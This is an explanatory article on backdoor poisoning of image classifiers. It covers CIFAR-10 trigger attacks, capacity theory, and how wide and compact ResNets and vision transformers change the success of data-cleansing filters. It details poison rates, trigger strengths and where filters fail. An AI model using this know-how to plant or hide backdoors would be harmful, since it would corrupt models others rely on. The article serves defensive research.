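# How network width affects backdoor-cleansing defences in image classifiers

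## What are backdoors, and what does it mean for a network to be wide or compact?

A backdoor in an image classifier is a hidden rule in the trained network. The network classifies ordinary images as its owner expects, but when an image contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, the network assigns it to a class the attacker chose. A trigger can be a few altered pixels, an object such as a pair of glasses on a face, or a texture spread over the whole image too faintly to notice. Some attackers plant the rule by tampering with the network's weights or training code. Others only add doctored images to the training set, and the network learns the rule when the owner trains it. The US standards agency NIST (2025) dates the first attack of this second type, BadNets, to 2017.

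Defences followed within a year. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how researchers test such defences, analysed 183 papers published since 2018. According to NIST, researchers designed most known defences for convolutional networks (the standard type for images) and for triggers that stay the same from one image to the next. But convolutional networks vary widely in size, and a defence that its designers tested on a large one may be used on a small one, such as one on a phone. Whether it still works depends partly on what "small" means, and the word has several meanings that are easy to confuse.

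### One poisoned training set

Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, built eighteen attacks on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. In one attack, which makes a good running example, they took 500 of the 5,000 training images of cars and brightened every other pixel, in a chessboard pattern, by 2 on a scale from 0 to 255. They then labelled these images "truck" and used them to replace the originals in the training set. Cars are the source class, the true class of the images that receive the trigger, and trucks are the target class, the one the attacker wants those images assigned to. The training set still has 50,000 images, of which 1% are poisoned. Of the 5,500 images labelled "truck", about 9% are poisoned.

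After that the attacker does nothing more, and does not know what network the owner will use. The training algorithm adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match the labels on both poisoned and clean images. The 4,500 untouched cars are labelled "car" and the 500 altered ones are labelled "truck", and only the chessboard consistently distinguishes the two groups. A network with enough capacity can fit both by learning the chessboard as a sign of "truck", without getting any worse at recognising ordinary cars.

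Two numbers describe how well the attack worked. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images that the network assigns to the target class. Here, the triggered images are the 1,000 test photographs of cars with the chessboard added. Clean accuracy is the network's accuracy on test images without a trigger. On a network of ordinary size, Xiang and colleagues measured an ASR of 99.2% and a clean accuracy of 92.1%, compared with a clean accuracy of 92.2% for the same network trained on unpoisoned data. This difference is well within the variation between training runs, so an owner who checks only clean accuracy could not tell that the network has a backdoor.

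The example is typical of the research literature, but it is probably easier to defend against than a real attack. Abad and colleagues would class it as a dirty-label attack because the attacker changed the labels, and they found that the vast majority of defences had been tested only against attacks of this type. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned images keep their correct labels, so a person looking through the training set would find no cars labelled "truck". Attackers usually need more poisoned images for a clean-label attack to work.

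### Cleansing the data and cleansing the network

A defender's options against a backdoor depend on what the defender has access to. In the first case, the defender trains the network. This defender has the whole training set and full control over training, but can't be sure that any given image is clean. The remedy is training-set cleansing, which means finding the poisoned images, removing them, and training again on the rest.

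Two rates measure how well the removal went. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of poisoned images that the defender removes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean images in the same class that the defender removes by mistake. Suppose a filter applied to the "truck" class removes 450 of the 500 poisoned images and 250 of the 5,000 clean ones. Its TPR is 90% and its FPR is 5%, but more than a third of the removed images were clean, and 50 poisoned ones are still in the training set. Because clean images far outnumber poisoned ones, even a low FPR can mean losing a lot of good data.

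The second possibility is that the defender has only a trained network, perhaps a downloaded one, and a small set of images known to be clean. This defender never sees the poisoned data and cannot train a replacement from scratch. Xiang and colleagues assume that such a defender will discard a network found to have a backdoor. NIST also lists ways to repair the network, by pruning (deleting some of its parts) or by further training. This kind of repair is called model cleansing. TPR and FPR don't apply to it because there are no poisoned images to count. Cleansing succeeds if the ASR falls while clean accuracy holds up. Nearly 60% of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed work on networks that have already been trained.

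The two situations also differ in who picks the size of the network. Somebody who receives a finished network cannot choose its size, but a defender cleansing a training set can choose the network used for filtering. Most cleansing methods begin by training a network on the suspect data and then examine how it responds to each image. Xiang and colleagues point out that this network need not have the same design as the one that is deployed. A defender whose filter works badly on small networks could therefore, in principle, filter with a large network and deploy a small one.

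### Filters, layers and activations

A convolutional network processes an image in a series of layers, each made up of filters. A filter is a small block of weights, usually a 3-by-3 grid for each channel of the layer's input. (A colour photograph has three channels: red, green and blue.) The network slides the filter across the input, multiplies the weights by the values underneath, and adds up the products. This produces a map of how strongly each part of the input matches the filter. Each map becomes one channel of the next layer's input, so a layer with 64 filters passes on 64 channels.

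Width is the number of filters in a layer. *Are wider nets better given the same number of parameters?* (Golubeva, Neyshabur and Gur-Ari, 2020) defines it equivalently as the number of output channels. Depth is the number of layers.

A layer's activations are the numbers it produces for a given image. The activations that matter most for backdoor defences come just before the final classification, where many modern networks average each channel over all positions in the image, leaving one number per channel. The final step computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of those numbers. If the last convolutional layer has 512 filters, the network reduces each image to 512 numbers, and whatever it uses to tell a real truck from a car with a chessboard on it must be contained in them. Several training-set cleansing methods use these numbers to search for poisoned images.

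### The same network in two widths

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced a family of networks that includes ResNet-18. ResNet-18 has an initial convolutional layer, then sixteen more in four groups of four, then a classification layer, which makes eighteen layers with weights. Shortcuts add the input of each pair of layers to that pair's output, which makes deep networks much easier to train.

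Xiang and colleagues trained two versions of ResNet-18. The wide version is the standard ResNet-18, so it is wide only relative to the compact one. It has 64, 128, 256 and 512 filters per layer in its four groups, while the compact version has 16, 32, 64 and 64. Without any attack, the wide version reaches a clean accuracy of about 92% on CIFAR-10 and the compact version about 91%. The gap is small because CIFAR-10 is easy and has few classes. They expect the wide version to be clearly more accurate on a large dataset such as ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

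Networks whose accuracy differs by one percentage point can differ greatly in size. A 3 by 3 layer with c input channels and c filters has 9 weights for each pair of input channel and filter, or 9c² in total. With 512 channels that is 2,359,296 weights, and with 64 channels it is 36,864. Cutting the width by a factor of 8 therefore divides the number of weights by 64. The first layer of a group often has fewer input channels than filters, because its input comes from the narrower group before it. Its weight count is 9 times the number of input channels times the number of filters. Adding up the layers in each of the four groups gives the following totals.

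| Group | Filters per layer, wide | Weights, wide | Filters per layer, compact | Weights, compact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 147,456 | 16 | 9,216 |
| 2 | 128 | 516,096 | 32 | 32,256 |
| 3 | 256 | 2,064,384 | 64 | 129,024 |
| 4 | 512 | 8,257,536 | 64 | 147,456 |
| All four | | 10,985,472 | | 317,952 |

The initial layer, the shortcuts and the classification step add a little more, bringing the totals calculated from the filter counts to roughly 11 million weights in the wide network and 0.3 million in the compact one. The compact network's first three groups are a quarter of the standard width, and its last group is an eighth. The last group produces the final activation vector, which therefore has 64 numbers instead of 512.

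### Four measures of size

The two ResNet-18s have the same depth, but the narrower one also has fewer weights in total and a shorter last activation vector. If a defence works on one network and fails on the other, this comparison alone cannot show which of the three differences is responsible. In other networks, these properties can vary separately.

A network can be made deeper without being made wider. Kaiming He and colleagues trained a series of networks on CIFAR-10 that all had three groups of layers, with 16, 32 and 64 filters, and differed only in the number of layers. The 20-layer network had 0.27 million weights, about as many as the compact ResNet-18. The 1,202-layer network had 19.4 million, well above the wide one, but its last activation vector still had only 64 numbers. It would count as large by total weights, yet a defence that filters images using the last activation vector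 would get the same number of values per image from it as from the compact ResNet-18.

Widening a network adds weights faster than deepening it, because the number of weights grows with the square of the width but only in proportion to the depth. *Wide Residual Networks* (Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 2016) kept the depth at 40 layers and doubled the width three times. The number of weights rose from 0.6 million to 2.2, 8.9 and 35.7 million, roughly quadrupling at each doubling, which is consistent with the c² in the formula. The last activation vector in this series also lengthens with the width, from 64 numbers to 512, so width and the number of weights again increase together.

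Golubeva and colleagues found a way to widen a network without increasing its number of working weights. They made ResNet-18 up to four times wider than standard and, before training, permanently set randomly chosen weights to zero, which kept the number of working weights at 11.7 million. An ordinary network four times as wide would have 180.6 million. The extra width alone raised accuracy on ImageNet from 68.0% to 70.5%, compared with 71.9% when the number of weights also grew. They did not study backdoors, but an experiment on backdoor defences would need this method to separate the effect of width from the effect of size.

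MobileNetV2, which Sandler, Howard and colleagues (2018) designed at Google for phones and similar devices, breaks the pattern in the opposite direction. It saves weights by splitting an ordinary convolution into two steps. First, a separate 3 by 3 filter passes over each channel, and then a set of 1 by 1 filters mixes the channels. For c channels in and c out, this takes 9c + c² weights instead of 9c². At 512 channels, that is 266,752 instead of 2,359,296, almost nine times fewer. The ImageNet version has 3.4 million weights, about 1.3 million of which belong to the final step that sorts images into 1,000 classes. By calculation, a version for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 needs only a little over 2 million.

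Most of MobileNetV2's blocks output few channels, between 16 and 320. The last convolutional layer then expands these to 1,280, which is the length of the last activation vector. Users can shrink the network further with a setting that scales down the width of its layers, but Sandler and colleagues exempted the last convolutional layer because smaller models did better that way. Even the smallest version they tested, with 1.7 million weights, ends in a vector of 1,280 numbers.

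| Network | Layers | Weights | Length of last activation vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact ResNet-18 | 18 | about 0.3 million (arithmetic) | 64 |
| Wide ResNet-18 | 18 | about 11 million (arithmetic) | 512 |
| Narrow ResNet, 1,202 layers | 1,202 | 19.4 million | 64 |
| Wide residual network, widest at 40 layers | 40 | 35.7 million | 512 |
| ResNet-18 at four times the width, most weights zero | 18 | 11.7 million | 2,048 (arithmetic) |
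| MobileNetV2, ImageNet version | about 50 | 3.4 million | 1,280 |

MobileNetV2 has more weights than the compact ResNet-18 but fewer than the wide one. Its last activation vector is 20 times as long as the compact network's and two and a half times as long as the wide one's. This makes it useful for testing explanations of why a defence fails. If long activation vectors cause the failure, the defence should fail on MobileNetV2 as it does on wide networks, but MobileNetV2 should behave more like the compact ResNet-18 if the cause is a shortage of weights. Xiang and colleagues trained MobileNetV2 on six of their eighteen poisoned training sets.

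## Are smaller networks harder to backdoor?

The compact ResNet-18 has about 35 times fewer weights than the wide one but has to recognise the same ten classes, so it may have less spare capacity for a backdoor. If a backdoor does take up spare capacity, narrowing the network should at some point make the trigger work less often or reduce clean accuracy.

### Room for a second rule

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, defined spare capacity exactly for problems with two classes, labelled +1 and −1. Let D be the distribution of clean images, h* the classifier that labels them all correctly, and H the set of classifiers the learner could end up with. For a neural network, H contains one classifier for every possible setting of the weights. Let C be a collection of sets of images, one of which might contain every photograph of a car with a chessboard added.

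The learner can memorise k sets on top of h* if C contains k non-empty sets X₁, …, Xₖ, no two of them overlapping, such that for every choice of labels b₁, …, bₖ there is a classifier ĥ in H with

- ĥ(x) = bᵢ for every image x in Xᵢ, and
- ĥ(x) = h*(x) with probability 1 for an image x drawn from D.

The memorization capacity, written mcap(h*, H, C), is the largest number k of extra groups of images to which the learner could assign any combination of labels while still classifying the clean images correctly.

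Manoj and Blum give a one-dimensional example. Suppose each input is a number between 0 and 1, and the learner can use any rule that switches between +1 and −1 at most d times. If the correct rule uses s switches, d − s are left over. Relabelling one isolated spot takes two switches, one away and one back, so the capacity is at least (d − s)/2, rounded down. With 10 switches available and 4 in use, the learner can relabel at least three such spots.

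For backdoors, the relevant sets are those the attacker can produce by applying one permitted trigger to every source-class image. Manoj and Blum prove that a successful attack exists if the capacity for these sets is at least 1. With enough poisoned examples in the training set, there is a high probability that a learner that makes no training errors will misclassify nearly all triggered images. If the capacity is k, the attacker can plant k backdoors with different triggers at once. If it is 0, no attack can meet their definition of success.

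A linear classifier, which separates the classes with a flat boundary, can have a large capacity for backdoor triggers or none. If the inputs have d coordinates but clean data vary in only s directions, the capacity is at least d − s, because the weights in the unused directions don't affect how clean inputs are classified. For example, if CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072 coordinates, varied in only 1,000 directions, a linear classifier would have room for at least 2,072 triggers. But if clean data fill a solid convex region and triggered inputs have to stay inside it, the capacity is 0, because any shift of the boundary would change the labels of some clean data. So the capacity depends on the data and the permitted triggers as well as on the classifier.

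A wide network can compute the same function as a narrow one by setting its extra weights to zero, so widening a network can raise its memorization capacity but never lower it. The theory supports the guess that small networks are harder to backdoor only to about this extent. Below some width the capacity for a given trigger might be 0, but Manoj and Blum calculated capacities only for simple classes of rules, not for anything like a ResNet. Above that width an attack exists, but the theorem doesn't imply that its success rate keeps rising, because extra capacity makes room for more triggers without strengthening the effect of any one of them.

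Spare capacity can make it easier for an attacker to choose a trigger. For linear classifiers with enough unused directions, Manoj and Blum prove that a randomly chosen trigger works with high probability, so the attacker doesn't need to know which directions the clean data occupy. However, the number of poisoned examples that suffices for their guarantee grows with the VC dimension of the model class H, the largest number of inputs that H can label in every possible way. Larger networks generally have a higher VC dimension. This isn't evidence that they are harder to backdoor, because real attacks may need far fewer examples than the guarantee requires.

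The proofs also assume that H contains a perfect classifier and that training always finds a classifier with the fewest possible training errors. Neither ResNet meets these assumptions exactly, since each misclassifies 8 or 9% of clean test images.

### The cost of poisoning fewer images

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, September 2026) analyses how strong a trigger must be when the attacker can poison only a few images. In the paper, π is the share of source-class images that the attacker poisons, and α is the strength of the trigger, meaning how far it moves an image. In the running example, π is 10%, or 500 of 5,000 car images, and α corresponds to brightening every other pixel by 2.

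The model is small enough to solve exactly. Each class of clean images forms a bell-shaped cloud of points. The poisoned images form a third cloud, which is the source cloud moved a distance α in the direction of the trigger. The classifier is a single artificial neuron that computes the score

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c

and chooses the class by the sign of the score. The first term is a weighted sum of the inputs, as in a linear classifier. The squared term is the neuron's one learnable feature, and it responds to how far the input lies along a direction u.

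The squared term has no effect in the frozen-feature case. Training on the poisoned cloud tilts the weights w against the trigger by an amount proportional to πα. Adding the trigger to a test image shifts it by α along the trigger direction, so its score moves towards the target class in proportion to πα × α = πα². To poison fewer images without weakening the attack, the attacker must keep πα² constant, so the strength α must grow in proportion to π^(−1/2).

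With feature learning, u aligns with the trigger, so the squared term detects it. Training gives this term a weight β proportional to πα², and the squared position of a triggered image contributes another factor of α². The trigger therefore shifts the score in proportion to πα⁴, and α has to grow only as π^(−1/4) to keep the shift the same size as π falls.

If the attacker poisons 100 times fewer images, 5 cars instead of 500, the trigger has to be 100^(1/2) = 10 times stronger with frozen features, or 100^(1/4) ≈ 3.2 times stronger with learned features. If these laws held for the chessboard, the attacker would have to brighten the pixels by 20 with frozen features but only by about 6 with learned features.

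In both cases the loss of clean accuracy is negligible when π is small, and the attack success rate has the same upper limit. For two classes that a clean classifier separates with 93% accuracy, this limit is about 98.5%. Feature learning lets the attacker approach the limit with a weaker trigger, but doesn't raise it.

To keep the mathematics exact, Seddik and Seddik fixed u in the direction of the trigger. When they trained u along with the other weights, its alignment with the trigger reached between 64% and 95% of the maximum, depending on the trigger's strength. They also tested the laws on pairs of classes from three image collections, including ships and birds from CIFAR-10, and recovered exponents close to −1/2 and −1/4. This was a fairly easy test, because the training points came from bell-shaped distributions fitted to the images rather than the images themselves. More persuasively,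 they trained a neural network with and without feature learning and found that it needed a weaker trigger with feature learning at every poison fraction they tried.

All of this compares two ways of training, so it doesn't predict how a layer with 64 filters would differ from one with 512. Width can't be used as a proxy for the training regime either, because the features of very wide networks barely change during training under some choices of initial weights and learning rate, but are learned under others.

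### Eighteen attacks on two ResNets

The 2020 comparison by Xiang and colleagues is a more direct test, because they trained the wide and compact versions of ResNet-18 on the same eighteen poisoned training sets. For each of six triggers, they built three attacks, with one, three and nine source classes, and poisoned between 500 and 600 images per attack. All eighteen attacks succeeded on both networks, with an ASR of 86.1 to 99.9% on the wide network and 86.5 to 99.6% on the compact one. The following figures are averages of the three attacks for each trigger.

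| Trigger | Mean ASR, wide | Mean ASR, compact |
|---|---|---|
| Chessboard, every other pixel brightened by 2 | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| One pixel in four brightened by 3 | 97.6% | 96.1% |
| Small cross | 98.9% | 97.3% |
| Small square | 96.1% | 92.8% |
| Four altered pixels | 98.8% | 97.9% |
| Small L shape | 89.9% | 89.2% |
| All eighteen attacks | 96.7% | 95.4% |

The compact network had a lower ASR in thirteen of the eighteen attacks, a higher ASR in four, and the same ASR in one. The difference is in the direction expected from the capacity argument, but it averages only 1.3 percentage points. The choice of trigger had a much larger effect, with the chessboard's ASR about ten points higher than the L shape's on both networks. The largest gap between the networks for a single attack was 7.5 points. Xiang and colleagues report only one figure for each attack and network, so some of the gaps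 may be due to variation between training runs.

Poisoning also lowered clean accuracy more on the compact network than on the wide one. Averaged over the attacks, accuracy on the compact network fell from 90.8 to 90.4%, while the wide network stayed within 0.1 points of 91.9%. But the compact networks that Xiang and colleagues trained on clean data varied from 90.4 to 91.3%, so a drop of 0.4 points is weak evidence that the backdoor was competing for the network's capacity.

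MobileNetV2, the phone-sized network, was no harder to backdoor. Xiang and colleagues tried the six attacks with three source classes on it, and the ASR ranged from 94.4 to 99.9%. (Their table seems to give ASR and clean accuracy in the opposite order to its caption.)

Even a small network may be able to learn a trigger. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, attached a two-layer branch to a 16-layer network and trained the two together on poisoned CIFAR-10 images. During the first few passes through the data, the branch had a higher ASR and a lower clean accuracy than the main network under five attacks. Their explanation is that poisoned images share a pattern, so the changes they make to the weights add up, while the changes from varied clean images partly cancel. The branch also had a mechanism for picking out important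 image regions, added to help it find triggers, so its small size wasn't its only advantage. Still, if two layers are enough to learn a trigger, a network too small to learn one may well be too small to classify photographs.

### Chip layouts

In *Bias Busters*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2020) found some support for the capacity argument in an unusual setting. Their networks examine small pieces of a chip's layout and flag hotspots, patterns likely to cause defects when a factory prints the chip. The attacker is a dishonest designer who adds a small metal shape to harmless layouts in the training data. The labels stay correct, but the network learns to treat the shape as a sign that a layout is harmless. The designer can then hide real hotspots by adding the shape to them.

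Liu and colleagues trained two networks on the poisoned data, a simpler one with four convolutional layers (16 or 32 filters each) and a more complex one with eight (32 or 64 filters each). The attack hid 81% of the triggered hotspots from the simpler network and 84% from the more complex one. They concluded that complex networks are more sensitive to malicious patterns in the data.

The test set has only 106 triggered hotspots, so that difference amounts to about three layouts. A fairer comparison subtracts the triggered hotspots that each design missed when Liu and colleagues trained it on clean data, which were 18% for the simpler network and 10% for the more complex one. Poisoning therefore raised the miss rate by 63 percentage points for the simpler network and 74 for the more complex one. This difference favours their conclusion more than the raw figures do, but it is still only about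 a dozen layouts.

The backdoor was also easier to remove from the more complex network. Liu and colleagues made slightly altered copies of every training layout, labelled them with a simulator, and trained on the enlarged dataset. Some alterations turned a harmless layout containing the attacker's shape into a hotspot, so the shape no longer guaranteed that a layout was harmless. With three copies per layout, the ASR fell from 81% to 68% on the simpler network and from 84% to 38% on the more complex one. With 50 copies, it fell to 8% and 4%, respectively. If capacity is the reason, it helps the defender as well as the attacker, because a higher-capacity network can also learn more readily that the shape is irrelevant.

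Liu and colleagues point out that each of these figures comes from one training run. The more complex network is both deeper and wider, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of width.

### When 1% was not enough

The clearest case of small networks resisting an attack comes from vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, represents each patch as a list of numbers, and updates the lists in a series of blocks. The length of the lists corresponds most closely to the width of a convolutional network. In an August 2026 paper, Zhu and colleagues used three transformers with 12 blocks each and lists of 192, 384 and 768 numbers. The wider models also have more attention heads, the components that exchange information between patches, but the comparison comes close to varying width alone.

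They took models already trained on clean data and trained them further on ImageNet images poisoned with the BadNets attack. When they poisoned 1% of the images, the ASR was 97% on the widest model and below 0.2% on the other two. To get a stronger attack, they then poisoned 10%, and the ASR was 97 or 98% on all three models. The figures with a defence come from their own method, which uses a small side branch to absorb the backdoor during training and then discards it.

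| Length of lists | ASR at 1%, no defence | ASR at 1%, with defence | ASR at 10%, no defence | ASR at 10%, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 192 | 0.19% | 0.13% | 97.89% | 0.76% |
| 384 | 0.15% | 0.14% | 98.12% | 0.61% |
| 768 | 97.02% | 1.26% | 97.27% | 0.08% |

The narrower models needed more poisoned images to learn the trigger, but once they had enough, they learned it as well as the widest model did. This looks like a threshold, but its location is unknown because Zhu and colleagues tested only two poisoning rates and one attack on these models.

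A shortage of weights is probably not the whole explanation. Assuming the usual design, the blocks of the narrowest transformer hold about 5 million weights, over fifteen times as many as the entire compact ResNet-18. One per cent of ImageNet is about 12,800 images, whereas 500 were enough to backdoor the compact ResNet. The transformers had already learned from clean data, while the ResNets started from scratch, and the two experiments also differ in trigger, dataset and training procedure. Any of these differences could matter as much as width.

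The table also shows that a weak attack can make a defence look more effective than it is. At 1%, the defence removed nearly the whole backdoor from the widest model, but there was almost none to remove from the narrowest, where the ASR was already 0.19%. The defended results alone, an ASR of 0.13% on the narrowest model and 1.26% on the widest, would therefore wrongly suggest that the defence works about ten times better on the narrowest. At 10%, where the attack worked on all three models, the order is reversed and the widest has the lowest ASR after the defence.

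A weak attack could make a training-set filter less effective. A filter that searches a network's activations relies on the network having learned something about the trigger. If it hasn't, the poisoned images may not stand out, and the filter will have a low TPR. This may do no harm if the defender deploys the same small network, but the poisoned images remain in the dataset and could backdoor a wider network trained on it. In the transformer experiment, the same dataset barely affected the two narrower models but gave the widest one a backdoor that worked 97% of the time.

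Comparing defences across widths requires each network's attack success rate (ASR) without any defence. Xiang and colleagues report it for both ResNets, and every attack had an ASR of at least 86% on each. So if a filter works on one of these networks and fails on the other, the difference is not due to a failed attack.

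## What happened when the same poisoned data were filtered with a wide and a compact network?

Xiang and colleagues filtered their eighteen poisoned training sets with both ResNets, and which network worked better depended on the filter. Spectral signatures and activation clustering, both from 2018, removed more of the poisoned images with the wide network. Cluster impurity, from 2019, removed most of the poisoned images with the compact network but none with the wide one.

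With each of the three filters, the defender trains a network on the suspect data, records its activations for every training image, and examines one class at a time. If the "truck" class contains both real trucks and cars with a chessboard on them, the network has learned to label images "truck" from two kinds of evidence, and the two groups may have different activations. The filters differ in how they look for the smaller group.

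### Spectral signatures

In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) look for the direction in which the activation vectors r₁, …, rₙ of a class's n images vary most.

1. Compute the average vector r̄ and subtract it from each rᵢ.
2. Stack the differences as the rows of a matrix and find its top singular vector v. This is the direction, as a vector of length 1, along which the activations are most spread out.
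3. Give each image the score τᵢ = ((rᵢ − r̄)·v)², its squared distance from the average along v.
4. Remove the images with the highest scores. The number to remove is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned images that the defender thinks the class could contain.
5. After doing this for every class, train a new network from scratch on what is left.

A small example shows when this works. In it, eleven images have only two activations each. Ten are clean, five at (0, 1) and five at (0, −1), and one is poisoned, at (8, 0). The poisoned share, 1 in 11, is the same as in the car-and-truck example. The variance is 5.3 horizontally and 0.9 vertically, so v is horizontal. The poisoned image scores 53 and each clean one about 0.5, so the filter removes the poisoned image. If the poisoned image were at (3, 0) instead, the horizontal variance would fall to 0.7 and v would become vertical. The poisoned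 image would then score 0 and every clean image 1, so the filter would remove clean images first.

Tran and colleagues prove a general version. Let ε be the poisoned share of the class, and suppose that neither group's variance exceeds σ² in any direction. If the squared distance between the two groups' averages is at least 6σ²/ε, some cut-off along v catches more than a share 1 − ε of the poisoned images and less than a share ε of the clean ones. With ε = 1/11, this guarantee requires the averages to be at least about 8.1σ apart, and the filter then removes at least 91% of the poisoned images and at most 9% of the clean ones. The condition is not necessary, so the filter may also work when the averages are closer together.

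In Tran and colleagues' own experiments on CIFAR-10, at most seven of the 500 poisoned images in the target class were left after filtering, whether the trigger was a pixel, an X shape or an L shape. Their ResNet was narrow, with 64 filters per layer in its last group, as in the compact ResNet-18, so a narrow network isn't enough by itself to make spectral signatures fail. But they took the activations from a slightly earlier layer, the second-to-last pair of convolutional layers, because on average this removed the most poisoned images.

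### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, divide each class's images into two clusters. They first compress the activation vectors to 10 numbers, because distances become less informative when vectors contain many numbers. The k-means algorithm then places two centres among the compressed vectors, assigns each image to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing. If the class is poisoned, the smaller cluster should contain the poisoned images, and the defender removes it.

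K-means produces two clusters whether or not a class contains poison. Chen and colleagues found that clean classes usually split roughly in half, and at worst 70 to 30, so a defender who removes the smaller cluster of a clean class loses between 30% and 50% of its images. The same can happen in a poisoned class if k-means splits the clean images by some natural difference instead of separating the images by the trigger.

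They propose three ways to decide whether a split is due to poison. The simplest is to compare the sizes of the clusters, since a very small cluster is suspicious. Another is the Silhouette score, which measures how well separated the clusters are. For each image, let a be its average distance to the other images in its own cluster and b its average distance to the images in the other cluster. The image's score is

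s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

and the Silhouette score is the average over all images. If a is 2 and b is 5, for example, s is 0.6. Chen and colleagues suggest treating a class as poisoned when its score exceeds a threshold somewhere between 0.10 and 0.15.

Chen and colleagues preferred a slower method, in which the defender trains a new network without the suspect cluster and then uses it to classify the images in that cluster. Most clean images should keep their label, while poisoned ones should be assigned to their source class. The defender divides the number of images that keep their label by the number assigned to the most common other class, and suspects poison if the ratio is below 1. For handwritten zeros, the ratio was 0.01 for a poisoned cluster and about 15 for a clean one. For CIFAR-10, testing both clusters in all ten classes would mean training 20 extra networks.

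Activation clustering identified nearly all the poisoned images in the original tests, which used handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews. The triggers in the image tests were a pattern of inverted pixels in the corner of a digit and a sticky note on a stop sign, both fairly conspicuous. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that subtler triggers, such as a single altered pixel on CIFAR-10, leave the activations of poisoned and clean images poorly separated.

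### Cluster impurity

Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2019), in *A Benchmark Study of Backdoor Poisoning for DNN Classifiers*, allowed for more than two clusters and added a test that uses the images themselves.

1. Fit a Gaussian mixture to the class's full activation vectors. This describes the activations as a combination of K bell-shaped clouds, called components, each with its own centre and shape.
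2. Choose K with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which equals p ln n − 2 ln L. Here n is the number of images, p is the number of values the fit has to estimate, and L is the likelihood of the activations under the fitted mixture. The best K is the one with the lowest BIC, so an extra component has to improve the fit enough to pay for its extra values.
3. Assign each image to its most probable component.
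4. Blur the images in each component slightly, pass them through the same network, and count how many change their predicted class.
5. Convert the count into an impurity score and remove every image in a component that scores above a threshold.

The blurring is meant to destroy the trigger while leaving a truck recognisable. The 2019 version replaces each pixel with the average of a 2 by 2 block. This completely removes the chessboard trigger, because every block contains two pixels brightened by 2 and two left unchanged, so the average rises by 1 everywhere. The network should then treat a car labelled "truck" like any other car.

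In 2019, Xiang and colleagues tested the filter on ResNet-20, another network with 64 filters per layer in its last group, using a trigger that altered one pixel. With 1,000 poisoned images from one source class, cluster impurity had a TPR of at least 96% at every trigger strength they tried, and removed less than 0.5% of the clean training images. Activation clustering had a TPR of 62 to 85%. Spectral signatures caught only 44 to 67% of the poisoned images, even with the cut-off set to remove half of all clean images, while removing half the images at random would have caught 50%.

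### Eighteen attacks and some help for the defender

Each filter in the 2020 comparison ran twice on the same eighteen poisoned training sets, once with the wide ResNet-18 and once with the compact one. Attacks with one source class used 500 poisoned images, those with three used 600 (200 from each), and those with nine used 540 (60 from each). The target class always kept its 5,000 clean images.

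| Trigger | Change to the image (scale of 0 to 255) | Source class when there is only one | Target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chessboard | Every other pixel by 2 | Car | Truck |
| One pixel in four | Those pixels by 3 | Car | Horse |
| Small cross | A few pixels by 70, in all three colours | Car | Truck |
| Small square | A few pixels by 80, in one colour | Ship | Cat |
| Four pixels | Each by 80 to 96, in one colour | Cat | Frog |
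| Small L shape | A few pixels by 70, in all three colours | Cat | Ship |

All six triggers are faint or tiny, so the results may not carry over to larger, visible ones such as a pair of glasses. The comparison of these three filters also used only CIFAR-10. Most triggers have their own target class, so a difference between two triggers may be due partly to the classes. The cleanest comparison is between the chessboard and the cross with one source class, since both are meant to make the network classify cars as trucks.

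Xiang and colleagues filtered the data with different networks from those whose attack success rates appear in the previous section. When training the networks in that section, they randomly cropped, flipped and rotated the images, which is common practice. They left this out for the filtering networks so that these would learn the exact trigger, which should make the poisoned images easier to find with both the wide and the compact network.

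They also gave two of the filters, spectral signatures and activation clustering, information that a real defender would not have, namely that there was an attack and which class was the target. They set spectral signatures to remove 1,000 images from that class, nearly twice the number of poisoned ones. Under the original rule, even a defender who knew the exact number of poisoned images would have removed only 750 to 900.

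Cluster impurity had to identify the target class without being given it. But Xiang and colleagues set its threshold separately for each width, choosing the value that detected the most attacks without raising false alarms on clean training sets. A real defender couldn't do this without knowing which training sets were poisoned.

The team had an interest in the outcome because it had invented cluster impurity and was introducing a fourth method, which searches for the trigger. Most of the help went to the rival methods, but two other choices may have hurt them. The team describes activation clustering as compressing the activations with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation, although Chen and colleagues had found independent component analysis more effective. The team also seems to have applied spectral signatures to the activations just before classification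 instead of the earlier layer that Tran and colleagues found best. Both choices apply to both networks, so they could explain the difference between the wide and compact networks only if they matter more at one width.

### How many poisoned images the filters caught

The figures below cover six of the eighteen attacks. Each entry gives the TPR, then the FPR, in per cent. Cluster impurity has no column for the wide network because it removed nothing with that network.

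| Trigger and number of source classes | Spectral signatures, wide | Spectral signatures, compact | Activation clustering, wide | Activation clustering, compact | Cluster impurity, compact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chessboard, one | 98.2 / 10.2 | 29.6 / 17.0 | 88.4 / 0 | 30.6 / 45.0 | 55.8 / 7.5 |
| Chessboard, nine | 98.7 / 9.5 | 16.9 / 18.3 | 97.6 / 0 | 23.0 / 41.7 | 96.5 / 0 |
| One pixel in four, one | 100 / 10.0 | 98.2 / 10.2 | 98.6 / 0 | 96.0 / 0 | 99.8 / 0 |
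| Small cross, one | 49.8 / 15.0 | 45.8 / 15.4 | 83.2 / 29.1 | 81.8 / 39.4 | 93.8 / 13.1 |
| Four pixels, nine | 97.8 / 9.6 | 57.4 / 13.9 | 92.4 / 0.4 | 83.5 / 30.8 | 98.3 / 43.9 |
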